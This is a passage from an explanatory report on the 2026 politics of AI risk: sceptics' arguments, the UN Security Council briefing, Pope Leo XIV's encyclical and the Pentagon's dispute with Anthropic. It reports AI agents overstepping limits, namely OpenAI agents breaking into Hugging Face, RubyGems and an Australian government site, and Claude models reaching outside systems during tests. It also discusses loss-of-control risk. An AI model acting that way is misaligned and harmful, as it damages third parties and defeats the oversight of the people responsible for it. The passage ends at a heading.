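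They also object to the panel's language. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand for behaviour, but it also describes agents as "willingly" risking their reward to benefit the group. They think the notes a model writes while it works are plausible text, not a record of its motives. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly criticises an industry that sees intention in everything its models do.

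They are right that OpenAI should answer for what it built, and the panel itself says that OpenAI neglected basic security. But the danger does not depend on whether an agent has motives. If ordinary training produces software that breaks into other companies, more capable software trained in the same way could do more damage. The panel also points out that liability has a limit, because some losses could be too large for any one firm to pay.

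Other sceptics dispute the numerical estimates of the risk. In September the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replies that no data support such figures, which make guesses look scientific. When Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to one question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent. That shows the worry was common in the field, but the median is still based on guesses.

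Warnings about AI can turn into deadlines, much as the IPCC's did. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, discusses Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If people drop the "could" when they repeat this, they turn a possibility into a deadline. Shendruk makes a similar slip in her own article, where she quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the date as 2030.

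Davila Montenegro also explains that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not show how likely extinction is. A proper forecast would need separate arguments that the systems will become much more capable, that someone will deploy them, and that they will defeat every safeguard. He sees good reasons to study catastrophic risk, but no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science.

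In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a broader alternative. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. A new drug, for instance, still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

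They take recursive self-improvement seriously too, but doubt that the usual tests measure it. Those tests mostly use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly at such tasks. When frontier agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This result could soon be out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the open-ended tests with better models.

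Their main practical point is that society should not depend on making every model safe. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want more "resilience", the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Hugging Face is a good example, because it caught the intruder largely with its own AI. But the incident also shows a weakness in their argument, because the slow-moving institutions that may delay a new medicine do little to delay an agent already connected to the internet.

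### Why doubt is different from calling it a hoax

These sceptics doubt the most extreme predictions, but none of them says the danger is invented. Tucker and colleagues come closest when they accuse the AI companies of opportunism that "serves to hype the models". But they accept that the break-in happened, and they want the law to hold the company responsible. Kapoor and colleagues want stronger defences.

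Trump applied the word "hoax" to much more than an AI takeover. Doubting a takeover is reasonable, since nobody has shown that one will happen. But the "all other things bad" in his post would have to include the attack on Hugging Face, and it is not plausible that the attack was a hoax. Hugging Face called the police before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI then admitted to something that embarrassed the company and exposed it to lawsuits.

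## How did the UN, other governments and AI companies respond?

Most leaders who spoke about AI in New York that week wanted more control over it, and on 23 September the heads of two American AI companies told the Security Council that they did too. But the speakers wanted different kinds of control, some of which Trump had not rejected.

### Guterres on pacing and killer robots

António Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, gave his farewell address to world leaders less than an hour before Trump spoke. He asked governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to add safeguards against its risks. Borenstein recalls that Guterres had already warned about AI in his first General Assembly address, about a decade earlier.

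Guterres cautiously used the word "pacing," which Amodei had put in the title of his essay ten days before. Guterres's call to "advance the conditions" for pacing did not include a speed limit or specify who would enforce one, so a government could do what he asked by paying for better safety tests.

He was blunter about weapons, saying that machines must never make life-and-death decisions and that "killer robots must have no place in our future". The phrase refers to weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2023 he had asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning those that work without human control, but they had not done so with three months of 2026 left.

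Killer robots and loss of control are separate problems, though Trump treated them as one when he mocked the warnings. A weapon that picks its own targets may be working as its makers intended. A treaty banning such weapons would not address the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and agents that follow their instructions could still guide drones.

Weapons that choose their own targets may already exist. Kentaro Toyama, who teaches information technology at the University of Michigan, said that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in August seemed to have chosen its target by itself (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, told the Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then. Ukraine also develops drones that use AI, so strict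 limits would restrict its army as well as Russia's.

### What other leaders wanted

French President Emmanuel Macron urged governments in the Assembly to act before young people suffered the consequences of AI. A country can do much of that alone, for example by setting age limits for chatbots, so his concern overlapped only slightly with the argument over global control.

Alexander Stubb of Finland listed three choices: "We can compete, cooperate or slow down." He preferred cooperation. Although he was one of the two organisers of the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, launched the day before, he did not put slowing down first.

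Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders at a side event that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". He planned to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, which includes the United States and China, works by consensus, so Washington can block an agreement there, as it can in the Security Council.

Australia is one of Washington's closest military allies. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The incident is a difficult case for the American position that each country should govern AI for itself, because the agent came from abroad.

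Poorer countries had a different worry. Borenstein reports that other nations did not want to be left behind while the United States and China raced each other. Pacing could help a country with no frontier laboratory, because a slower frontier is easier to catch up with. But it could also hurt if new rules made powerful models expensive to build, because the countries that already had them might keep the technology to themselves.

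### Why France called a Security Council session

The presidency of the Security Council rotates every month, and the holder can choose topics for special meetings. France held it in September and convened a high-level session on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

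Several AI incidents were already public. Hugging Face had reconstructed the July attack and counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public software library. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. France had not signed the leaders' call, yet Barrot went further than its signatories, who asked governments only to "explore" a new institution.

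Barrot compared AI to the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the dawn of the atomic age. He said the international community had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, to get the benefits and avoid the worst.

The history of nuclear regulation is less encouraging than he made it sound. In 1946 the United States itself proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built large nuclear arsenals. Governments did eventually regulate nuclear technology together, but the International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957, with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

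### What the four briefers asked for

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video.

The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited Reuters as saying that both were expected to brief the Council. But a French official had named only the other four the day before, according to *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and 尚 and 谭 listed the same four after the meeting. The Chinese companies therefore seem not to have spoken. If so, the Council did not hear from any of the laboratories that American companies cite as a reason to hurry.

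**Bengio** made the most demanding requests. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he says developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and then safe to deploy. He also says frontier AI should need a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do, and its makers should have to carry liability insurance.

Insurance would give AI companies a financial reason to be careful, because an insurer can charge a reckless company more or refuse to cover it. It works best when there have been enough accidents to estimate the risk of future ones, and AI has had few. The worst accidents could also cost more than any insurer can pay. Since 1957, the United States has handled that problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping what they owe after an accident.

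Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation for their speed. He said that the race is "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves", and that companies that say they would slow down if they could can do so. Any one company can slow down, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. Bengio seemed to recognise this, since he told governments not to count on companies slowing down by themselves.

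**Altman** largely agreed with Bengio, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

Taken literally, his principle would stop frontier AI development, because nobody can prove that the risk is zero. He proposed a looser rule for companies, that they should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. How strict this rule is depends on who judges the case, and Bengio was clearer than Altman that outsiders should judge it.

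Altman wanted governments to have common standards for measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He added that the standards should not entrench established companies and should suit both open and closed models, which reads like an answer to David Sacks's earlier charge of regulatory capture.

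He also said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that they should go through democratic processes and governments accountable to their people. American officials use much the same argument against international bodies. His appeal to democratic accountability was an odd fit for the Security Council, where China has a veto.

**Amodei** began with a benefit, a newly discovered molecular machine that might lead to a new way of editing genes. He then made three proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

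- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check one another's promises
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents

None of these restricts how fast companies may improve their models, though such a limit was the central idea of his essay. Verification would have to come before the limit, so he may have been asking for the part that governments could accept first.

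The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method. A new ban would therefore add to it mainly by making AI companies block requests for help with such weapons, or by letting outsiders check that they did. It should also have been the easiest proposal for Washington to accept, because Trump had offered a year earlier to use AI to verify compliance with the convention.

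**Delangue** was the only briefer whose company had been the victim. Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself, and he told the Council that it relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Safeguards meant to stop hacking may also block defenders, because a defender who pastes an attacker's code into a chatbot can look much like an attacker.

He therefore distrusted safety measures that rely on secrecy. He thought the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better tools than defenders, and a few companies or countries have better tools than everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and possibly a duty to share complete agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Hugging Face makes money from sharing models, so this would benefit it. But its experience in July also gave him good evidence that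 defenders need access to strong tools.

Delangue warned against letting fear drive decisions and criticised science-fiction imagery and descriptions that make AI sound human. Barrot's reference to HAL 9000 was a fairly good example of what Delangue was criticising.

### Where they differed, and how much Trump had rejected

All four wanted governments to set up better reporting of AI incidents. In aviation, such reporting lets one airline learn from another's near miss before it has a crash of its own. The four disagreed about who should see the reports. Altman proposed secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Delangue wanted the wider community to see the full record. Publishing everything would help more defenders, but it could also show attackers which methods work and expose private data that the agent had found.

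They also differed over when safety checks should start. Altman would apply them before training, and Bengio before both training and deployment. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make everything it releases safe (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). That promise covers only releases, but his plan for embedded evaluators includes training, so he was probably closer to Altman than the promise suggests.

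ABC News also notes that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. The releases alone do not break their promises, because pacing as Amodei defines it does not rule them out. But the public had only the companies' word that they had spent enough time on safety.

Roytburg wrote beforehand that Altman and Amodei would ask the UN for "close to the opposite" of what Trump wanted. Roytburg was right that they disagreed with Trump but overstated how much, since neither is reported to have asked for an international agency that could ban a model. The greatest conflict was over verification, because a system that lets other states check American promises would give foreigners some access to American companies. But Trump could have gained access to Chinese companies in return.

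Incident reporting would hardly count as control. That same week, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The administration was also open to common standards, but it wanted industry to lead them, while Altman wanted governments to use them to check compliance.

Bengio's licences would conflict more with Trump's domestic position than with what he told the UN. National authorities normally license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, even where an international body has set common standards. An American regulator could likewise license AI without a global scheme. But licensing would be a much larger guardrail than a strong and smart president, which Trump considered sufficient.

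### How the great powers answered

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He invited allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. He was one of the few speakers to use Trump's new name for AI.

Kratsios's refusal was narrower than Trump's "any attempt". He rejected a new structure and a pause, which leaves room to use existing structures and to set limits short of a pause. None of the four briefers that afternoon is reported to have asked for the complete halt he rejected.

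Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the company heads were saying the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He therefore wanted governments to make companies more transparent and prepare better for accidents. He thought countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place, whereas Kratsios usually argues that regulation puts those benefits at risk.

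China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted a broadly agreed global framework "at an early date", according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said people must always make the final decision when armies use AI. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization and invited more countries to join.

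Much of Fu's speech was about access. He said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and he condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. He probably meant American limits on chip exports, but "small circles" would also fit the "democratic coordination" in Amodei's plan.

In Xinhua's account, Fu did not propose slowing frontier development or letting inspectors into laboratories. China would accept the global framework that Trump rejected, but it had not said it would accept the checks that would make a framework useful for safety. At home, China does regulate AI, with rules on algorithms and training data and a requirement to label AI-generated content, according to Reuters. On 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Chinese authorities also issued an updated AI safety framework with a revised classification of the risks and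 new recommendations.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant above all keeping people in control of AI. But he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. This is close to the American position on who should decide, though Russia had joined China's new organisation.

These positions made a Council decision unlikely. The United States could veto a resolution creating a new authority, and Russia might too, given its insistence on national control. Accounts of the meeting mention no resolution or joint statement. Daniel Forti, who oversees UN affairs at the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but that "it hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

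### Reactions in the United States

Some people in the US were already inclined to welcome Trump's refusal. Roytburg describes two groups that had been attacking AI safety advocates. One was Trump's political base, where hostility to international bodies was already strong. The other was venture capitalists who distrust effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the early research on AI risk. The investors object to the influence of a small network of like-minded people, and that objection would apply to a domestic regulator as much as to the UN.

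Some critics, such as Lance Ulanoff, thought the new name mattered less than the policy behind it. AFP put the name in its headline, but the refusal still drew attention, and other outlets led with the "globalist scheme" within a day.

Henry Hoffmann, the Chicago computer scientist who had faulted both Trump and Guterres, thought there should be no "sides" on whether powerful autonomous systems need adequate control. He told Borenstein that the interesting debate was over which mechanisms provide that control. The four briefers had spent most of their time on that question, but Guterres and Trump had spent little time on it.

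Republicans in Congress who wanted a safety law could applaud Trump for rejecting UN control and still vote for the bill that senators of both parties were preparing, because it would be American law. Steve Bannon, who had spent years attacking "globalists", had already shown at the AI safety rally that an opponent of globalism could also support AI safety. Trump's pledge to encourage AI and "not rein it in" was more divisive. It set Bernie Sanders against Speaker Mike Johnson, Trump's ally on the issue.

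Some company heads kept their ties to the White House. Trump was about to host a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Roytburg names Altman, Jensen Huang and Apple's Tim Cook among the expected guests, but not Amodei.

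## What did Pope Leo XIV say against him?

Six days after Trump's speech, Pope Leo XIV told reporters that experts' concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" and were not "fake news". In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not name Trump or use Trump's word "hoax". But the two men disagreed, and Leo had set out his reasons four months earlier in an encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter addressed to the Church and often to the wider public.

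Leo was born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago and became the first American pope in May 2025. He leads about 1.4 billion Catholics but has no vote in the General Assembly, where the Holy See, the Church's central government, is an observer.

### The answer on the plane

On the evening of 28 September, Leo took questions from journalists on his flight from Metz to Rome after four days in France. They asked whether he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe or even wipe out humanity, and what the United States and China should do to make it safe. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reply.

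Leo said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but he thought people should take the experts seriously. He said that closing one's eyes and saying nothing would happen was "probably not the most responsible way". He wanted political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organisations to meet and discuss what was already happening and what might come. He added that the Vatican had set up its own commission on AI and was trying to ensure that the technology never reached a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

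Leo avoided the part of the question about the two great powers, naming neither country and giving neither specific advice. Some AI researchers had put a number on the danger that month, but he did not.

The Vatican published a transcript in Italian, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026). Leo told the reporters he would begin in English, so the English reports are probably a better guide to his exact words than an official translation.

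One of Leo's sentences was clumsy and can be read two ways. He said he did not think the concerns were "fake news, as some have said", and then added "to try and cause whether financial or some other kind of benefit". He may have meant that some people accuse the experts of inventing a danger for gain, or that the people who call it fake news are themselves seeking a benefit. The Italian version in il Giornale's *Leone XIV a tutto campo* (2026) favours the second reading, which would make the remark an attack on the sceptics' motives. The first is more likely, because Jensen Huang of Nvidia had recently made that accusation against the cybersecurity industry, and Leo went on to talk about Huang.

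### His criticism of Huang

Leo said he had read that day that "the head of Nvidia", Jensen Huang, claimed to have found a way to build guardrails into AI. Lotz explains that this was software to help secure AI agents. But Leo said Huang was the same man who wanted no limits and no government regulation.

Leo seems to have seen a contradiction between Huang building guardrails and wanting governments to stay out of safety. But Huang treats safety as good engineering, so he can consistently do both. He also accepts existing product liability law, so "no limits" overstates his view.

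Relying on Nvidia's guardrails is still a worry, because a customer in a hurry can leave them switched off, and without regulation nobody outside the industry decides whether they are good enough. Leo did not give these reasons. He said only that it was a problem people needed to sit down and talk about.

### How the press brought Trump into it

The reporters added Trump's name themselves. The Associated Press and Euronews' *'I don't think that is fake news as some have said'* (2026) both used "contradicting Trump" in their headlines, though the Euronews summary used the more cautious "appeared to target." The Irish Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI’s threat to humanity* (2026) described a "stark contrast" between the two men.

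This was a reasonable inference, because Trump was by far the most prominent person to have dismissed the fears that month and has used the phrase "fake news" constantly since his first term. But "as some have said" refers to more than one person, and the remark about financial benefit fits Huang better than Trump. Euronews also gave its story an alternative headline in which Leo called for "additional international AI safety guardrails", but in his quoted words he asked only for a meeting.

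Leo may have deliberately avoided mentioning Trump. In April the two had argued publicly over Leo's opposition to the American and Israeli war in Iran. Trump claimed in a post that the Church had chosen Leo only because he was American, and wrote, "If I wasn't in the White House, Leo wouldn't be in the Vatican." Leo replied that he was not a politician and would keep speaking against war, according to *Following Trump's critical post, Pope Leo continues his plea for peace*, on the American bishops' website (USCCB). He told the Associated Press (2026) that debating Trump was "not in my interest at all". Leo had also criticised the administration's crackdown on migration, so AI was at least the third subject on which they disagreed.

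### Why he took the name Leo

Two days after his election, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the Industrial Revolution. He thought the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to AI.

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but also argued that wages must be enough to live on, that workers may form associations, and that the state should protect the poor. He accepted the factories and wanted rules for their owners. Leo XIV takes much the same approach to AI. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed his own encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

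Trump had also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, telling the UN that AI would be bigger. He took this as a reason not to stifle AI's growth, whereas the pope was thinking of what the Industrial Revolution had done to workers.

### What "Magnifica Humanitas" argues

In *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo begins by saying that technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" (paragraph 4) nor "inherently evil" (paragraph 9). But he also says that it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it.

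If AI reflects the people who build and finance it, the public has an interest in who those people are. Lopez reports in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* that Leo also says AI tends to amplify the power of those who already have economic resources, so he does not think a few rules will be enough. Bernardelli (2026) reports in *Magnifica Humanitas* that Leo also wants people to question the "new monopolies" formed around data.

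The encyclical's central demand, in paragraph 110, is that people "disarm" AI. Leo writes there that AI is a power and "already an environment in which we are immersed" (quoted in Corre, 2026, *Magnifica humanitas*). An individual can refuse to buy a product but cannot easily opt out of an environment, which helps to explain why Leo does not leave the matter to consumers.

Leo uses "disarm" to mean freeing AI from systems that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", not dismantling it. He compares this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Nation Thailand summarises his principle as a demand that moral discernment and public control accompany every powerful technology.

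The nuclear comparison is imperfect because nuclear disarmament means destroying the weapons, while Leo wants hospitals and schools to keep the benefits of AI. The Church's own record also suggests how hard it is to get powerful states to agree. In 2017 the Holy See was one of the first to ratify the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Leo bases his argument about war on his view of what AI is. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes him describing machine learning as "a form of statistical adaptation based on data and feedback". In his view, an AI system has no body, feels neither joy nor pain and has no moral conscience, so it cannot make moral judgements in a person's place, least of all in war. António Guterres reached the same conclusion about "killer robots" in New York.

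Leo's argument does not depend on machines having a will of their own. By the time he spoke on the plane, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that software can do harm without one. This is a reply to any sceptic who might use the same description to argue that mere statistics cannot threaten anyone.

The Associated Press says that Leo called in the encyclical for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown in its development. According to Lopez, he asks for a commitment to both deeper scientific research and moral and spiritual discernment, so that human intelligence "with its conscience and freedom" always sets the limits. A slowdown fits this reasoning because if research runs far ahead of discernment, people will be using the technology before they have decided what it is for. Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September, mainly wanted to give engineers time to make models safe. Leo's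 concern is broader, and he would still object to an AI system that worked perfectly if a few companies used it to dominate everyone else.

### A launch with Anthropic's co-founder

Leo presented the encyclical himself, a task popes usually leave to cardinals and experts. He did so on 25 May in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into what happens inside AI models. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together". He called it a sign of hope that they could listen to one another "with our differences".

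Leo also said he had come to want AI "disarmed" after talking to people in the industry, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern (Mares, *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*). Eleven days earlier, he had said that investment in AI and high-tech weapons was leading the world into a "spiral of annihilation" (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’*).

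Inviting Olah had advantages for the Vatican, which wanted to influence Silicon Valley and could draw on Anthropic's knowledge of the frontier models it builds. But Anthropic is also one of the companies whose power worries Leo, and David Sacks later suggested that its call for a slowdown might be a bid for rules that keep competitors out. Anyone who agreed with Sacks could say that the pope had lent the company his authority. The encyclical itself offers Anthropic little advantage, however, since a campaign against new monopolies would affect the leading laboratories first.

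### Paris and Metz

Leo returned to AI on 25 September, the first day of his French visit. In Paris he warned against "a paradise of machines" and asked people to put human beings back at the centre of their thinking, according to RTL's *Un paradis de machines* (2026). At the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, he lamented the paradox that people celebrated artificial intelligence while they "discarded" human dignity. The Trump administration had already decided to take the United States out of UNESCO at the end of the year.

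Leo spoke about international cooperation in Metz on 28 September, a few hours before the press conference. McLellan (2026), in *Pope Leo says pursuing peace is not 'naive'*, describes the speech as a sweeping defence of multilateralism, the practice of settling problems among many countries through shared institutions. Leo said relations between nations were becoming "increasingly barbaric" and called dialogue and multilateralism "the best antidote to the desire for domination". He was speaking about peace in general, but his position was close to the opposite of what Trump had told the General Assembly.

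### Where pope and president disagree

Trump and Leo disagree about whether the danger is real, though by less than the headlines suggest. Trump had called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. Leo said that it could happen, but not that it would. He also said that specialists were worried and that it was irresponsible to assume they were wrong. He offered no technical evidence of his own, so his remarks should not change anyone's estimate of the risk by much. His argument was about how to act when experts are worried and nobody knows how likely the danger is.

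The White House said that day that Trump had meant only the Democrats' use of the issue. If so, Leo had not contradicted him, but that explanation fits Trump's posts poorly.

They disagree more clearly about limits. Leo wants governments to regulate AI and the industry to slow down, while Trump wants to encourage AI and leave abuses to law enforcement. Leo would presumably welcome prosecutions of those abuses, but he wants much broader public control.

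Trump and Leo disagree most about who should govern AI. In his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII argued that some problems had become too large for any one state and needed a public authority with worldwide reach. Benedict XVI repeated the call in a 2009 encyclical. An American who fears "globalist bureaucrats" would find both alarming. But John XXIII also wrote that countries must create such an authority by agreement, not by force, and that it must leave to each state whatever the state can handle, a principle Catholics call subsidiarity. Subsidiarity resembles Michael Kratsios's case for governing AI locally, except that it also allows a higher authority to step in when the local one cannot cope. An AI agent that crosses borders could well be such a case.

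On the plane Leo asked for a meeting that included technology executives and social organisations, not a world authority or a treaty. Trump could have accepted without giving up any power. He was already talking to some of the executives. He had said on Sunday that he planned to have dinner with Amodei, and he and Speaker Mike Johnson were due to meet the heads of technology companies on Tuesday.

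Neither man thinks AI is bad in itself or that people should panic about it. Both also fear that a few people could gain too much control over it, but Trump's officials mostly worry about regulators and large established companies, while Leo worries about the companies and armies that already have it.

### The case against the pope's view

Some of the strongest objections to Leo's position predate his remarks on the plane. Peter Thiel, the technology investor who co-founded Palantir, has argued since at least 2025 that fear of catastrophe is the greater danger. In interviews and lectures that year, he said that people frightened by AI, nuclear war or climate change might accept a single world government in exchange for safety, and that it would be a tyranny no one could escape. Thiel, a Christian, identifies such a government with the biblical Antichrist.

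Without the theology, this is a serious argument. A body strong enough to stop anyone in the world from building dangerous AI could also abuse that power, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. The argument is weaker against national laws, or against an agreement that countries can leave. Leo's suspicion of domination should also make him wary of a very powerful regulator. John XXIII's conditions are meant to address this problem, but nobody has tested whether they would hold in practice.

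Other critics doubt that a pope should be advising engineers at all. In November 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen mocked a post in which Leo asked AI builders to exercise moral discernment, and then deleted his reply. Leo has no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape control, and on the plane he relied on specialists who disagree with one another.

Catholics need not treat every policy in an encyclical as binding. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, that on many concrete questions the Church has no reason to offer a definitive opinion and should encourage honest debate among experts. A Catholic could agree with Leo that people must never hand moral decisions to a machine and still believe that a slowdown would help China or that new regulations would do more harm than good.

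In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance, the most powerful Catholic in the administration, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he thought the Church was. In September 2026, he backed Trump when the president called fears about AI a hoax.

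## What did the US government do about AI in practice?

The Trump administration refused binding international rules on AI, as the president had told the General Assembly it would. But it also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and put heavy pressure on individual American companies, especially Anthropic. Much of this began before the speech.

### The Justice Department case Trump did not name

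Trump said in New York that his government had already used the Justice Department on AI, but it is still unclear which case he meant. He also promised to "watch it closely through the Department of Justice", according to the Reuters report *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* (Rozen and Slattery, 2026).

The Justice Department had worked on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and that month the department announced cases over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Neither fits his remark well, because the team was created to fight state regulation rather than rein in AI companies, and the smuggling cases were not against developers of frontier models.

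Trump may have been thinking of Anthropic, since his post of 14 September had named Amodei as an example of someone his administration had stopped. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* took that post to mean that the country already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies. But the best-known action against Anthropic came from the Pentagon and was not a prosecution. The Justice Department's part was to defend it in court.

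### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused to drop the two exceptions.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon confirmed this in writing the following week. The Pentagon relied on procurement laws that let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts if an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. Roytburg calls the label rare, and Congress wrote those laws mainly with foreign adversaries in mind.

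Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably punishment for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second law while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

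The Pentagon reasonably argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. That would justify ending the contract and buying from someone else, but it does not show that Anthropic was a security risk, especially since Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make the company supply its models.

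The dispute shows that a president can hurt an AI company within days without any new law, which supports Trump's claim that he already had a lot of power. But the government acted against Anthropic because the company insisted on limits, so in this case the government was trying to remove a safeguard.

Roytburg reports that the administration also stalled the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the government caused, because Anthropic had itself restricted access. In April the company gave Mythos only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

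If officials did hold Mythos back, they may well have had good reason, since a model that is very good at hacking could do serious damage. But they would have decided whether a company could release a model, the power that supporters of regulation want a regulator to have. A regulator would normally have to publish its criteria and apply them to Anthropic's competitors too.

### The agreement with Xi Jinping

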